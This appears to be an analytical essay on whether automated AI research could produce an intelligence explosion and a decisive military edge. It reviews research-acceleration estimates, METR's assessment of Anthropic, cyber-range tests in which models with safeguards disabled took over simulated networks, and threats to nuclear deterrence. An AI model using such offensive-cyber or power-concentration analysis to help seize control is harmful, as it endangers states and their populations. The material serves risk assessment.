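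Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in early 2025, for the research group Forethought, that fully automating AI research could cause an intelligence explosion through software alone. Davidson and Houlden then estimated its speed and size in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their model includes a jump in speed when AI takes over the research, a limit on how far software can improve, and diminishing returns to researchers working in parallel. They assumed that *r* starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. If AI automates the research, they put the chance at about 60 percent that more than three years of progress would fit into less than one, and at about 20 percent that more than ten years would. These percentages depend heavily on their judgment about poorly measured inputs.

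All these estimates also assume that AI can do every part of the research. Suppose a training process has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that stage's computing needs to zero, the whole process would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress is fast where AI is useful and then stalls on the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology: each chip does more research, and fewer tasks need a person. The second effect matters a great deal in a model with such bottlenecks, because extra copies of an AI add little while a necessary task still needs a person.

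### Whether research would run short of chips

Researchers have to test their ideas, which in AI usually means training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of released models. Twenty million automated researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for chips.

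How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two, σ. A high σ means that researchers can largely replace experiments with thought. A σ near zero means that research needs both in fixed proportions, just as extra drivers are useless without extra lorries. In Whitfill and Wu's baseline model, thinking and computing are strong substitutes, so research could accelerate without more chips. In their alternative model, experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and the estimate of σ is about zero. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu later wrote with Cunningham, describes the earlier estimates as inconclusive.

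Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training, so automated researchers could run more and more tests on the same chips. This answer fails in Whitfill and Wu's alternative model, where an algorithm that makes experiments more efficient also increases the effective size of the largest models, so a useful experiment has to be larger too. Chan and colleagues think researchers might get around this problem by learning to predict from small experiments what will work at full scale. Developers already do this to some extent, but no one has shown that it works for every kind of improvement.

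There is some evidence that new algorithms need more hardware to be useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had cut the computing needed for initial training about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If this is a basic feature of AI, automated researchers could produce excellent algorithms that bring little benefit until someone builds more data centres. Another explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers looked for algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for different ones.

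Time and data could also slow the loop. The largest training runs can take three months or more, and the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress past 2028. Chan and colleagues note that AI can generate its own training data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In biology, it may have to wait for laboratory results, which are slower and noisier. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that "narrow" acceleration, in AI research and other easily checked tasks, is more likely in the near term than acceleration across all tasks.

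A shortage of chips would weaken the case for an intelligence explosion, but it would not necessarily help the follower. If progress depends mainly on experiments, a country with several times as many chips can run several times as many experiments, and its lead may grow steadily even without an explosion. If better algorithms can replace experiments, research may accelerate sharply, but a follower with fewer chips could also take part.

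### What AI was contributing by the autumn of 2026

Companies report that AI does a rapidly growing share of their work. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. According to Anthropic's September figures, as restated by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It also reported finding no sustained doubling in its rate of progress.

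These two findings are compatible. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. The speed-up could be larger if AI also helped people with the remaining 74 percent, or smaller if it had taken over the least important tasks. The share of work that AI does is therefore a poor measure of how fast research is going.

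OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It meant a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam saw no upward trend in OpenAI's results on real research tasks. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

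Chan and colleagues write that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it. They tentatively extrapolate that AI will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. Chan's 21 co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Pachocki and Clark have unusually good information, but they work for companies that benefit when people believe the paper's conclusion. Hinton and Bengio, who have no such employer, signed the same conclusion.

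The RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. It adds that AI companies publish no systematic figures on how much of their improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the technical studies, found systems that modify themselves, retain the useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making further changes. None had shown reliably accelerating improvement.

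### How strong the feedback loop is

Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how close this loop is to sustaining its own acceleration. They multiplied the strengths of the three links, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. They set the return to research effort at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. They set the response of capability to algorithms at 6.5, based on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, research effort therefore has to grow by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, for each point AI gains on the index.

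Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that the actual figure has been at most 9 percent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. By 2026 Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. They also expect the gain per point to rise, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

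More recent evidence comes from Cunningham's employer, METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. The main result, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, though people remained in control of the research and mostly used AI as an assistant.

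Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the case for a sustained acceleration depends on counting Anthropic's unreleased models. Someone looking only at the public models could argue that the pace jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and did not otherwise change.

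Outsiders can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Salvaggio emphasises this, as well as METR's close ties to the industry and the timing, with Anthropic about to sell shares to the public. These are good reasons for caution about the exact figure, but they give little reason to think the acceleration is imaginary. METR was free to disclose which of its findings depended on redacted material, and its conclusion about safety was less favourable to Anthropic than the company's own. In a separate paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low.

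METR's result does not show that the loop has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares AI progress to an epidemic, which grows when each case causes more than one new case. AI progress amplifies itself when each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, after allowing for the growing difficulty of research. The number of further improvements can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1 if something else is driving it, such as the far greater computing power that companies have recently been giving AI workers. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Part of the recent speed-up may come from such a shift, which no company can repeat many times.

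Employees' estimates have risen since Cunningham and colleagues made their calculation. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the gain that staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken literally, this doubling would pass the threshold of 15 percent a point if the newer model scored no more than five points above Mythos 5. But the staff's own work is only part of research effort, and people judge such gains badly. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, vague questions and framing.

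### What a six-month lead would be worth

Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its AI research starts to run ten times faster. Over the next six months, it makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. The follower, still working at the old pace, only reaches the point where the leader's acceleration began, so the gap grows from six months of progress at that pace to five years.

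How the gap changes next depends on the follower. The table gives the gap in years of ordinary progress. In the fourth case, research speed is proportional to the number of chips, so the follower, using the stolen system, does research at twice the old pace, while the leader does it at ten times the old pace.

| What happens | At the start | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The follower stays at the old pace | 0.5 | 5 | 9.5 |
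| The follower accelerates equally, six months later | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| The follower steals the system after six months and has as many chips | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The follower steals it after six months but has a fifth of the chips | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| The follower accelerates six months later, and progress stops five years ahead | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

If the follower accelerates six months after the leader, it remains six months behind, but those months now contain ten times as much progress. The gap in progress then stays constant while both sides keep up that pace, and would grow further if research kept getting faster. In the worked example with *r* at 1.4, if the follower took the same path six months later, the leader's software would be about 2.6 times as good as the follower's near the start, and about 40 times as good once the leader reached the tenfold pace.

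The leader's advantage in chips, which separates the two theft cases, may matter less than its size implies. Under the assumptions of Chan and colleagues, a developer with a fifth of OpenAI's computing power could still run the equivalent of 4 million researchers. If those researchers already have more ideas than they can test, another 16 million may add little, and the number of experiments each side can run would matter more.

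A ceiling makes the advantage temporary. In the last row, the leader reaches the ceiling after six months and the follower catches up over the next six. The leader would be ahead for about a year, and the gap would be measured in years for only part of that time. To keep an advantage, the leader would have to use that year to stop the follower or to build things that AI software alone can't replace.

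The size of the gap also depends heavily on the assumed tenfold pace. Davidson and Houlden consider it more likely that AI would make at least three years of progress in one. At three years, a six-month lead would become a gap of a year and a half. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War requires a gap of 20 to 30 years. A six-month lead would grow that large only if progress ran 40 to 60 times faster throughout, and even then the gap would be in AI, and new weapons would still have to be developed.

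Chan and colleagues accept that an intelligence explosion could turn a state's modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. They also say that diffusion could help preserve checks on power. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between firms or states could lead to large gaps in capability. Neither group estimates how likely the follower is to copy the leader in time. The rows of the table differ in this likelihood.

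### Whether the leader could keep its discoveries to itself

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that gradual change could lead to a decisive advantage, which many people associate with a sudden explosion in one laboratory. By a "soft takeoff" he meant roughly a repeat of the Industrial Revolution, 10 to 100 times faster. His opponents, who often cited the AI researcher Paul Christiano, expected continuous growth across many projects. They thought that trade and theft would spread technology, that rivals would always be only slightly behind, and that coalitions would form against the leader.

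Kokotajlo answered that even a small lead might be enough to dominate others. States with a technological lead of about 30 years have sometimes been able to do so. If technology advances 10 times faster, a three-year lead represents as much progress as a 30-year lead did before. If it advances 100 times faster, a lead of less than four months does. Kokotajlo thought a leading project could keep such a lead partly by hoarding its innovations instead of publishing or selling them.

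The argument depends on how quickly innovations leak. Suppose a follower normally learns of a discovery six months after the leader makes it. If research becomes ten times faster but leaks still take six months, the follower is five years behind, measured in ordinary progress. If leaks also become ten times faster, the delay shrinks to about 18 days, and the gap is still equal to six months of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo conceded that his argument fails in this second case. The second case is a serious possibility because the AI that speeds up research could also help a follower hack laboratories, sort through stolen files or work out how a rival's product was made. But leaks that depend on hiring a rival's employees or reading published papers would still happen at human speed.

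Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* later called one of his key arguments "importantly flawed" and replaced it with an improved version. He recommended leaving the original post out of a collection of the best posts of 2019. Converting a calendar lead into a capability gap is simple arithmetic and doesn't depend on that post. His critics instead dispute whether the calendar lead would survive as research accelerates.

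They also object that a leader that keeps its best system to itself gives up sales that help pay for chips. Kokotajlo's side can reply that the leader may sell an older model and reserve the best one for its own research. If progress depends mostly on buying computing power, the richest project could pull ahead even while everyone shares ideas.

Anthropic's recent behaviour fits the reply about older models. The models behind the acceleration METR found were unreleased, and Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions partly by saying that full disclosure would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He gave safety and commercial secrecy as his reasons, but the redactions have the same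 effect as hoarding. Chinese developers can still learn from METR's report that AI can roughly double the pace of AI research, which is useful for deciding how to allocate scarce chips.

So far nobody has shown that the acceleration is widening the gap between the United States and China, and the usual measure, calendar time, would make a wider gap easy to miss. If China was seven months behind in October 2025, its pace has not changed, and the best American systems have since improved 1.9 times as fast as before, then a year later the gap would have grown from 7 months of progress at the old pace to about 18. Yet China's lag in calendar time would have risen only from seven months to a little over nine, because the American systems would have taken less time to make the same amount of progress. Published estimates of the lag for 2026 differ by more than that increase. The change would be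 much clearer in scores on the Capabilities Index, where the gap would be about 21 points instead of 8. Epoch AI did measure a gap of 8 points between open-weight and closed models, but that was before Anthropic finished training the three unreleased models.

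## Whether better AI brings overwhelming conventional and cyber superiority

To turn an AI advantage of several years into military supremacy, the leader has to invent weapons, test them, produce them in quantity, train forces to use them and develop doctrine, the shared rules for how those forces fight. It then has to use them against an enemy who adapts. More or better thinking could speed up some of this work, but much of it depends on factories, materials and physical trials.

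| Link in the chain | What AI could speed up | What still takes physical time |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Design, simulation, comparing many options | Experiments with new materials, engines or sensors |
| Testing | Planning trials, analysing results | Live trials in realistic conditions |
| Production | Factory layout, scheduling, quality control | Building plants and machine tools, supplying materials and power |
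| Training | Simulators and instruction | Large exercises |
| Doctrine | Wargames and ideas for tactics | Trying the ideas out with real forces |
| Use in war | Planning, targeting, speed of decisions | Moving forces, supplying them, replacing losses |

The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that major American weapons programmes take almost 12 years on average to deliver even a first version. Suppose design takes three of those years and AI cuts it to a month. The weapon would still take about nine years, and a follower six months behind in AI could spend more than eight of those years working on a similar weapon or a defence against it.

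Peacetime bureaucracy causes part of that delay. Ukraine made more than two million drones in 2024, and Ukrainian and Russian engineers often counter each other's changes within weeks. A state ahead in AI would therefore gain most quickly from weapons that are cheap, easy to build and mostly software, which are also the easiest to copy.

In his paper for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), published by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon expects some lag between idea and use in nearly every case. Even if an AGI designed a superb drone swarm, people would have to make thousands of small decisions to set up factories for it and prepare the armed forces to fight with it. These people have different goals and different information. Fearon therefore suspects that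 AGI will most help the state that uses it to make its defence industry radically more efficient, which he thinks depends more on good government than on AI. The argument is weaker if AI workers replace most of the people whose disagreements cause the delay.

### What the Gulf War shows

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a technological gap can decide a war is the defeat of Iraq by an American-led coalition in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the coalition had no great advantage in troops or tanks. Attacking such defences normally takes three to five times as many soldiers as the defender has, yet the ground war lasted 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the victory to a technological lead, which he puts at 20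 to 30 years, in guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and through dust.

Aschenbrenner uses that estimate to judge how long an AI lead has to be, but it is rough. Many Iraqi tanks were 1950s and 1960s designs, but the best ones, the Republican Guard's T-72s, dated from the early 1970s, about a dozen years before the American M1A1. The coalition had also bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the 100-hour ground war began.

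Stephen Biddle, another political scientist, offered a different explanation in the journal *International Security* in 1996. He noted that US Marines with older tanks and lightly armoured vehicles also suffered very few losses, which better tanks can't explain. Iraqi crews made serious mistakes. Many piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, and the sand revealed their positions without stopping shells. Units also failed to post lookouts far enough forward to warn of an attack. Biddle argued that technology and skill each increased the other's effect, because sights that can find a tank in a sandstorm are most deadly against crews who have not hidden theirs. In simulations of one battle, American losses rose steeply if analysts took away the Americans' best equipment or corrected the Iraqis' mistakes.

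Biddle's critics objected in the same journal the following year that he gave too little credit to air power, which had broken many Iraqi units' will to fight, and relied too heavily on simulations of a single battle. Daryl Press doubted that such a lopsided victory had required both advantages. Biddle answered that the Iraqi units that stood and fought still had enough tanks to inflict heavy losses if they had used them well.

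Nobody in this debate denied that technology helped the coalition greatly. But if Biddle is right, the same technological lead would help much less against an army that made few mistakes. AI complicates his argument because it could supply skill as well as equipment, by planning operations, training crews or driving the vehicles itself. A state with much better AI might then have advantages in both skill and technology, which Biddle thinks multiply each other.

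Iraq also lacked most of what makes a great power hard to defeat. The coalition spent more than five months building up its forces in Saudi Arabia, and Iraq did little to stop it. Iraq imported its best weapons, had no ally willing to fight for it and had no nuclear weapons. The coalition only wanted to free Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. The war is good evidence that a skilled force with much better technology can destroy a weaker army in open desert. But China or Russia could attack ports and airfields during the build-up and answer an invasion with nuclear weapons, so the war is very poor evidence that such a force could make either country submit.

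### An enemy who adapts

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a companion paper from Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) argues that AGI's military advantages are uncertain and "easy to overstate". He considers the benefits of better decisions and faster decisions separately.

Competent enemies limit the value of better decisions by acting unpredictably. Suppose an attacker can choose between two equally good routes, the defender can block only one, and the attacker tosses a coin. Even a perfectly intelligent defender will guess right only half the time. Fearon also uses the example of a coin toss, but adds that it keeps the plan secret only until the order goes out. After that, better sensors might reveal which route the attack is taking, so AI could still help the defender by noticing sooner.

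Weisiger's historical example is Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The plan worked because French and British generals were slow to realise that the main attack was coming through the Ardennes. If they had reacted faster, they could have cut off the German army. An AGI might have found the same plan, but it could not have removed the risk that the generals would react in time. Weisiger also expects a military AGI to have blind spots that an enemy would have good reason to look for, because current systems are impressive at solving problems but still make basic errors.

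Swarms of drones that react faster than people might overwhelm a local defence, but in Ukraine both sides have countered drones with jamming and simple netting. Any system that gives one side a big advantage also becomes the other side's first target. An army that relied on AI would keep losing equipment, and how quickly its factories could replace the losses would limit how well it could fight. Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders on land, because better targeting makes it more dangerous for attackers to cross open ground.

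Weisiger and Fearon both expect AI to bring real military gains. Weisiger thinks that armies without advanced AI will fall further behind, but that many of the benefits of speed will come well before AGI. Fearon notes that Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and that if China were the first to have AI-enhanced targeting, it could disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. These gains could decide who holds a particular territory, which is far less than dominance over every other state.

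Their argument is strongest when the gap is small or the war is long. To adapt, an enemy needs time and the technical ability to understand what it is facing. The Iraqi army had 100 hours once the ground war began. If AI produced a 50-year gap and the leader struck without warning, the follower might lose its best forces before it learned anything useful from the fighting.

### Whether machine labour could speed up the whole chain

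The best reply to the argument from delay is that much of the delay is the time people take to do their work. Engineers redesign parts, inspectors check them and managers wait for each other's decisions. Billions of AI workers could do most of this at the same time. They could run many trials in parallel and replace others with simulations, and once they had good robots, they could build the factories too.

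Determined states have already shortened these delays considerably with human workforces. American factories delivered about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and more than 95,000 in 1944. The Manhattan Project produced a working bomb three years after the army took charge of it in 1942, and the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing that design. No physical law would prevent AGI from matching this pace across many weapons at once.

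But the leader would first have to build the robots and find the metals and electricity to make more of them. Whether a short lead is enough depends on how fast output grows. If weapons output doubles every year, as American aircraft production did during those four years, a state with a six-month head start produces only 1.4 times as much as a follower on the same path. If output doubles every month, the leader produces 64 times as much. The reply therefore holds only if industrial output grows far faster than it ever has, or if the lead is several years long.

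Simulation is also less useful in war than in programming, where a computer can quickly check whether the code works. Nobody has test data from a war between modern great powers. Fearon points out that this would make it very hard to tell whether an AI's forecast of such a war was any good. A leader might therefore be unwilling to risk a war even with weapons that would win it.

A single invention might make large-scale production unnecessary. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) warned that AGI might lead to the sudden appearance of a "decisive wonder weapon". This is the first of RAND's five problems, and the second is a broader shift in the balance of power. In the RAND paper behind the testimony, Mitre and Joel Predd write that breakthroughs rarely have an immediate, decisive effect, and that an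 institution's capacity to adopt a technology usually matters more than being first to have it. Fearon thinks the first two problems are too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack.

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is an AI that is extremely good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's computer systems. It is the most plausible candidate because software needs no factories and an attacker can use it as soon as it works.

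### What AI achieved in cyber tests in 2026

The Last Ones, a cyber range from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), simulates a network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network, and Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to take over the network.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had succeeded in six of ten attempts. That version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an attack on an industrial control system.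 By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to finishing The Last Ones on average, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. The Last Ones is weakly defended and has a route through it planted by its designers, whereas Zero Energy has much stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. "It was solved the first time we used it," AISI said, as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The table's run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

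| Range | Model | Successful attempts | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | April |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | May |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | May |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | December |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | December |
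| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December |

The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Although such attacks are cheap, more computing power still helps. An earlier AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found that performance rose by about the same amount each time the computing budget was multiplied by a given factor, with no sign of levelling off. A state with many more chips could therefore attack more targets and spend more computing power on each.

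The models do worse on some real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on actual software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier, "Elite".

### How a test range differs from a defended military network

The Last Ones has no defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy is more realistic because it runs automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI responds to an intrusion. Help Net Security also reports that AISI had switched off an important Windows security feature for technical reasons and that the machines lacked recent security updates. It adds that a badly configured router let the models reach internal services without the hacking that should have been required, although they still had no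 login details.

AISI had also disabled the safeguards that stop the models from helping with attacks. A criminal using the public version probably would not get the same results, but a government that controls the model could disable the safeguards too. AISI gave the models no human help either, whereas a military attacker would have experts working with them. AISI therefore describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post.

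Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design of Zero Energy, warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also said it does not show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

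An important military network would usually have people watching it around the clock, use equipment unfamiliar to attackers and have no direct connection to the internet. Weisiger argues that AGI would have no reliable way across an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks. Stuxnet crossed one to reach Iran's centrifuges, probably on removable drives, but the operation took years of preparation and needed someone to carry the drives inside. An AI could write better code for such an attack, but that wouldn't make it easier to get a drive into the building.

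Military systems can be easier targets than company networks because armed forces keep equipment for decades and can't always update it quickly. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office reported that Pentagon testers had found critical weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. The report said testers had taken control of some systems with fairly simple tools, largely without anyone noticing. If other armed forces have similar problems, an AI as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra might find many weaknesses to exploit once it got inside their systems.

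### Whether a temporary cyber advantage could disarm a state

To disarm a great power through its computers, an attacker would have to get into many separate systems, stay hidden in all of them and disable them at about the same time. If there were 20 such systems and the attacker had an independent 95 percent chance against each, it would disable all 20 only 36 percent of the time. Even 12 successes in 12 attempts on Zero Energy are compatible with a true success rate just below 80 percent. The attacker's odds are better if many systems share the same flaw, or if disabling most of them is enough.

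The defender would then start repairing the damage. Russia tried something similar on a small scale in February 2022, when it disabled thousands of satellite modems, including ones the Ukrainian military used, about an hour before its invasion. Ukraine switched to other means of communication, and Starlink terminals began arriving within days. Fearon expects that the loss of command networks would usually be temporary, so an attacker that wanted to remove a rival's forces would have to follow up with physical attacks. It would therefore need conventional forces already in position, and producing and training those forces is slow.

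Still, Fearon concedes that a one-sided cyber advantage could greatly strengthen conventional operations in the short run. The leading state would have to find every intrusion in its own systems while disabling the enemy's communications, sensors and targeting. He doesn't know whether this is realistic, or whether a state could do it without the enemy noticing beforehand. If both sides had similar abilities, he thinks war might become slightly less likely, because no commander could be sure that his own systems would work.

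Such an advantage would tend to fade as defenders found and patched the same flaws. Defenders can also use AI, and they have access to their own source code and machines, which an outside attacker lacks. Haigh expects open-weight models with cyber skills comparable to Astra's during 2027. Even a state without a frontier developer could then use one to inspect its networks.

But the leader may have a better model by then. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while the two newer models solved it in every completed run, so one generation can make a great difference. A follower that stayed six months behind might keep patching flaws that an older model could find while the leader exploited new ones. Patching also does not remove an intruder who has already got in and hidden a way back. Haigh advises organisations to patch within hours, which is hard for a company and often impossible for a ship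 at sea or an aircraft whose software needs certification.

The most likely benefit of a cyber lead is therefore a series of short opportunities. If the leader's forces were ready, a few days of confusion might let them sink a fleet within range or seize an island before the defenders recovered. Conquering a country the size of China or the United States would take much longer, and most of the fighting would happen after the defender had restored its networks or learned to manage without them.

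## Whether an AI lead could defeat nuclear deterrence

A leader that sank its rival's fleet after a cyberattack would still face the rival's second-strike capability, its power to retaliate even after a nuclear attack. This is the strongest obstacle to the claim, because the rival can deter the leader without matching it in AI, wealth or conventional arms, as long as it keeps some nuclear weapons safe and seems willing to fire them.

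Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI, though AI will strain it. They explained the argument in detail in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, published in March 2026. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and that the United States and South Korea together are about 1,000 times as rich as North Korea. Neither advantage has let the United States get its way on the issues those governments care about most. Between nuclear powers, he says, the outcome depends less on which side is stronger than on which side cares more and will accept a higher risk of nuclear war. Governments tend to care most about their territory and survival, and anyone trying to rule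 the world would have to threaten both.

Many nuclear states protect their weapons by keeping several kinds. The United States has missiles in hardened silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. To escape retaliation, an attacker could destroy these weapons before launch, block the order to fire them, or shoot them down in flight. In the AI Frontiers article *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) adds that the attacker must also prevent the victim from launching as soon as its sensors detect the attack, and that the attacker's leaders must be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

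### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Nuclear weapons on submarines are the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but only low-frequency sound travels far. The ocean distorts that sound and is getting noisier, while submarines are getting quieter. According to Winter-Levy, submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide underwater.

AI could help find submarines by combining weak signals from many sensors, including sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that picks up wakes on the surface. Pimpale proposes a large constellation of radar satellites, a second constellation that uses lasers to find submarines down to 200 metres, and underwater drones to follow whatever the satellites find. He acknowledges that the radar works only in certain conditions, the lasers need clear weather, and the satellites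 give only temporary fixes. The plan therefore depends on the drones. Today's underwater drones have little endurance and can't communicate secretly over long distances, and the attacker would need enormous numbers of them, some in waters that the follower's navy patrols.

The country behind in AI could jam the sensors used to track its submarines or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Modern War Institute suggests using drones that imitate a submarine's signature. Russian and Chinese submarines also tend to stay near home, where their own forces can watch for trackers. Winter-Levy cites a paper by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

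Navies don't always adapt in time, however. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, but it never tracked them well enough for a disarming strike. Faster science could also make a 20-year forecast out of date early. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) give an illustration in which AI makes the science of undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, it would be 50 years ahead of the level otherwise expected when the last of America's planned Columbia-class submarines retires. The illustration concerns scientific knowledge, and somebody would still have to build the sensors and spread them across the oceans.

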